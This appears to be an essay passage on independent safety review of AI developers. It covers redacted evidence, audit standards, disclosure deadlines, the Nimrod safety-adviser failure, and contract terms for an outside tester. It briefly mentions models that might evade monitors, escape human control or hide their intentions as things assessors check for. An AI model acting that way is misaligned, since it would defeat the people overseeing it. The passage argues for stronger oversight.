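Companies have good reasons to keep some safety evidence private. A description of how a model nearly evaded its monitors could help somebody build one that succeeds. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That reason is consistent with its view that AI is moving too fast, but a company trying to protect its commercial secrets would say the same thing.

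METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and list the important evidence that it couldn't discuss. That is much better than publishing nothing, but the public still has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, because there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without a standard, an auditor can only offer an opinion, and other researchers can't develop a standard from evidence they never see.

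Cotra's worry applies most to the hardest questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions. Many simpler questions have clear answers, and an outsider can already check whether a company ran the tests in its framework, on the right model, before the date it promised. When evidence has to stay private, developers could let a second, independent group see the same material and publish its own conclusion. If the two groups disagreed, readers would learn that the redacted evidence was ambiguous.

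Delay is a weaker objection to embedded review than to last-minute review. If a developer had to wait four months for Apollo Research after finishing each model, it would soon look for a faster reviewer. Assessors who are present throughout training can do most of their work before the model is ready. Delaying publication of their findings is riskier. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to have time to fix findings before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole, which attackers could exploit once they read about it. But the period needs an end date, because a fault that is hard to fix could otherwise stay secret indefinitely. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw, then publish whether or not it has been fixed.

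Outside review can itself become box-ticking. This is the most serious objection to it, because it has happened. The RAF's Nimrod had an independent safety adviser, QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE Systems' work on the safety case without reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ's involvement made the safety case look better checked than it was, which is arguably worse than having no adviser.

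Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned Rubio-Licht in an interview that AI evaluations could likewise become "a checkbox exercise". She wants measurement standards, a clear division of responsibilities, ways to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the problems evaluators find. The last of these probably matters most, because METR can tell Anthropic that it has plausibly crossed a threshold, but Anthropic decides what happens next.

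The retailer can build some of this into a contract. It might pay an outside tester for five days before each general release and agree to these terms:

- The tester chooses which checklist items to repeat and sees the original criteria, with every change since the first release.
- The report goes to the retailer's board as well as to the operations director.
- The retailer may remove customers' details from the report but not its conclusions, and the tester may say that something is missing.
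- The director answers each finding in writing within 30 days, and a failed blocking item stops the release until the tester has repeated the check.

The tester would then see that the leak limit had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 7,000, and the director would have to explain the change to the board. The retailer could still hire a more lenient tester next year. To make that harder, the board, rather than the director, should choose the tester and sign a contract for several years.
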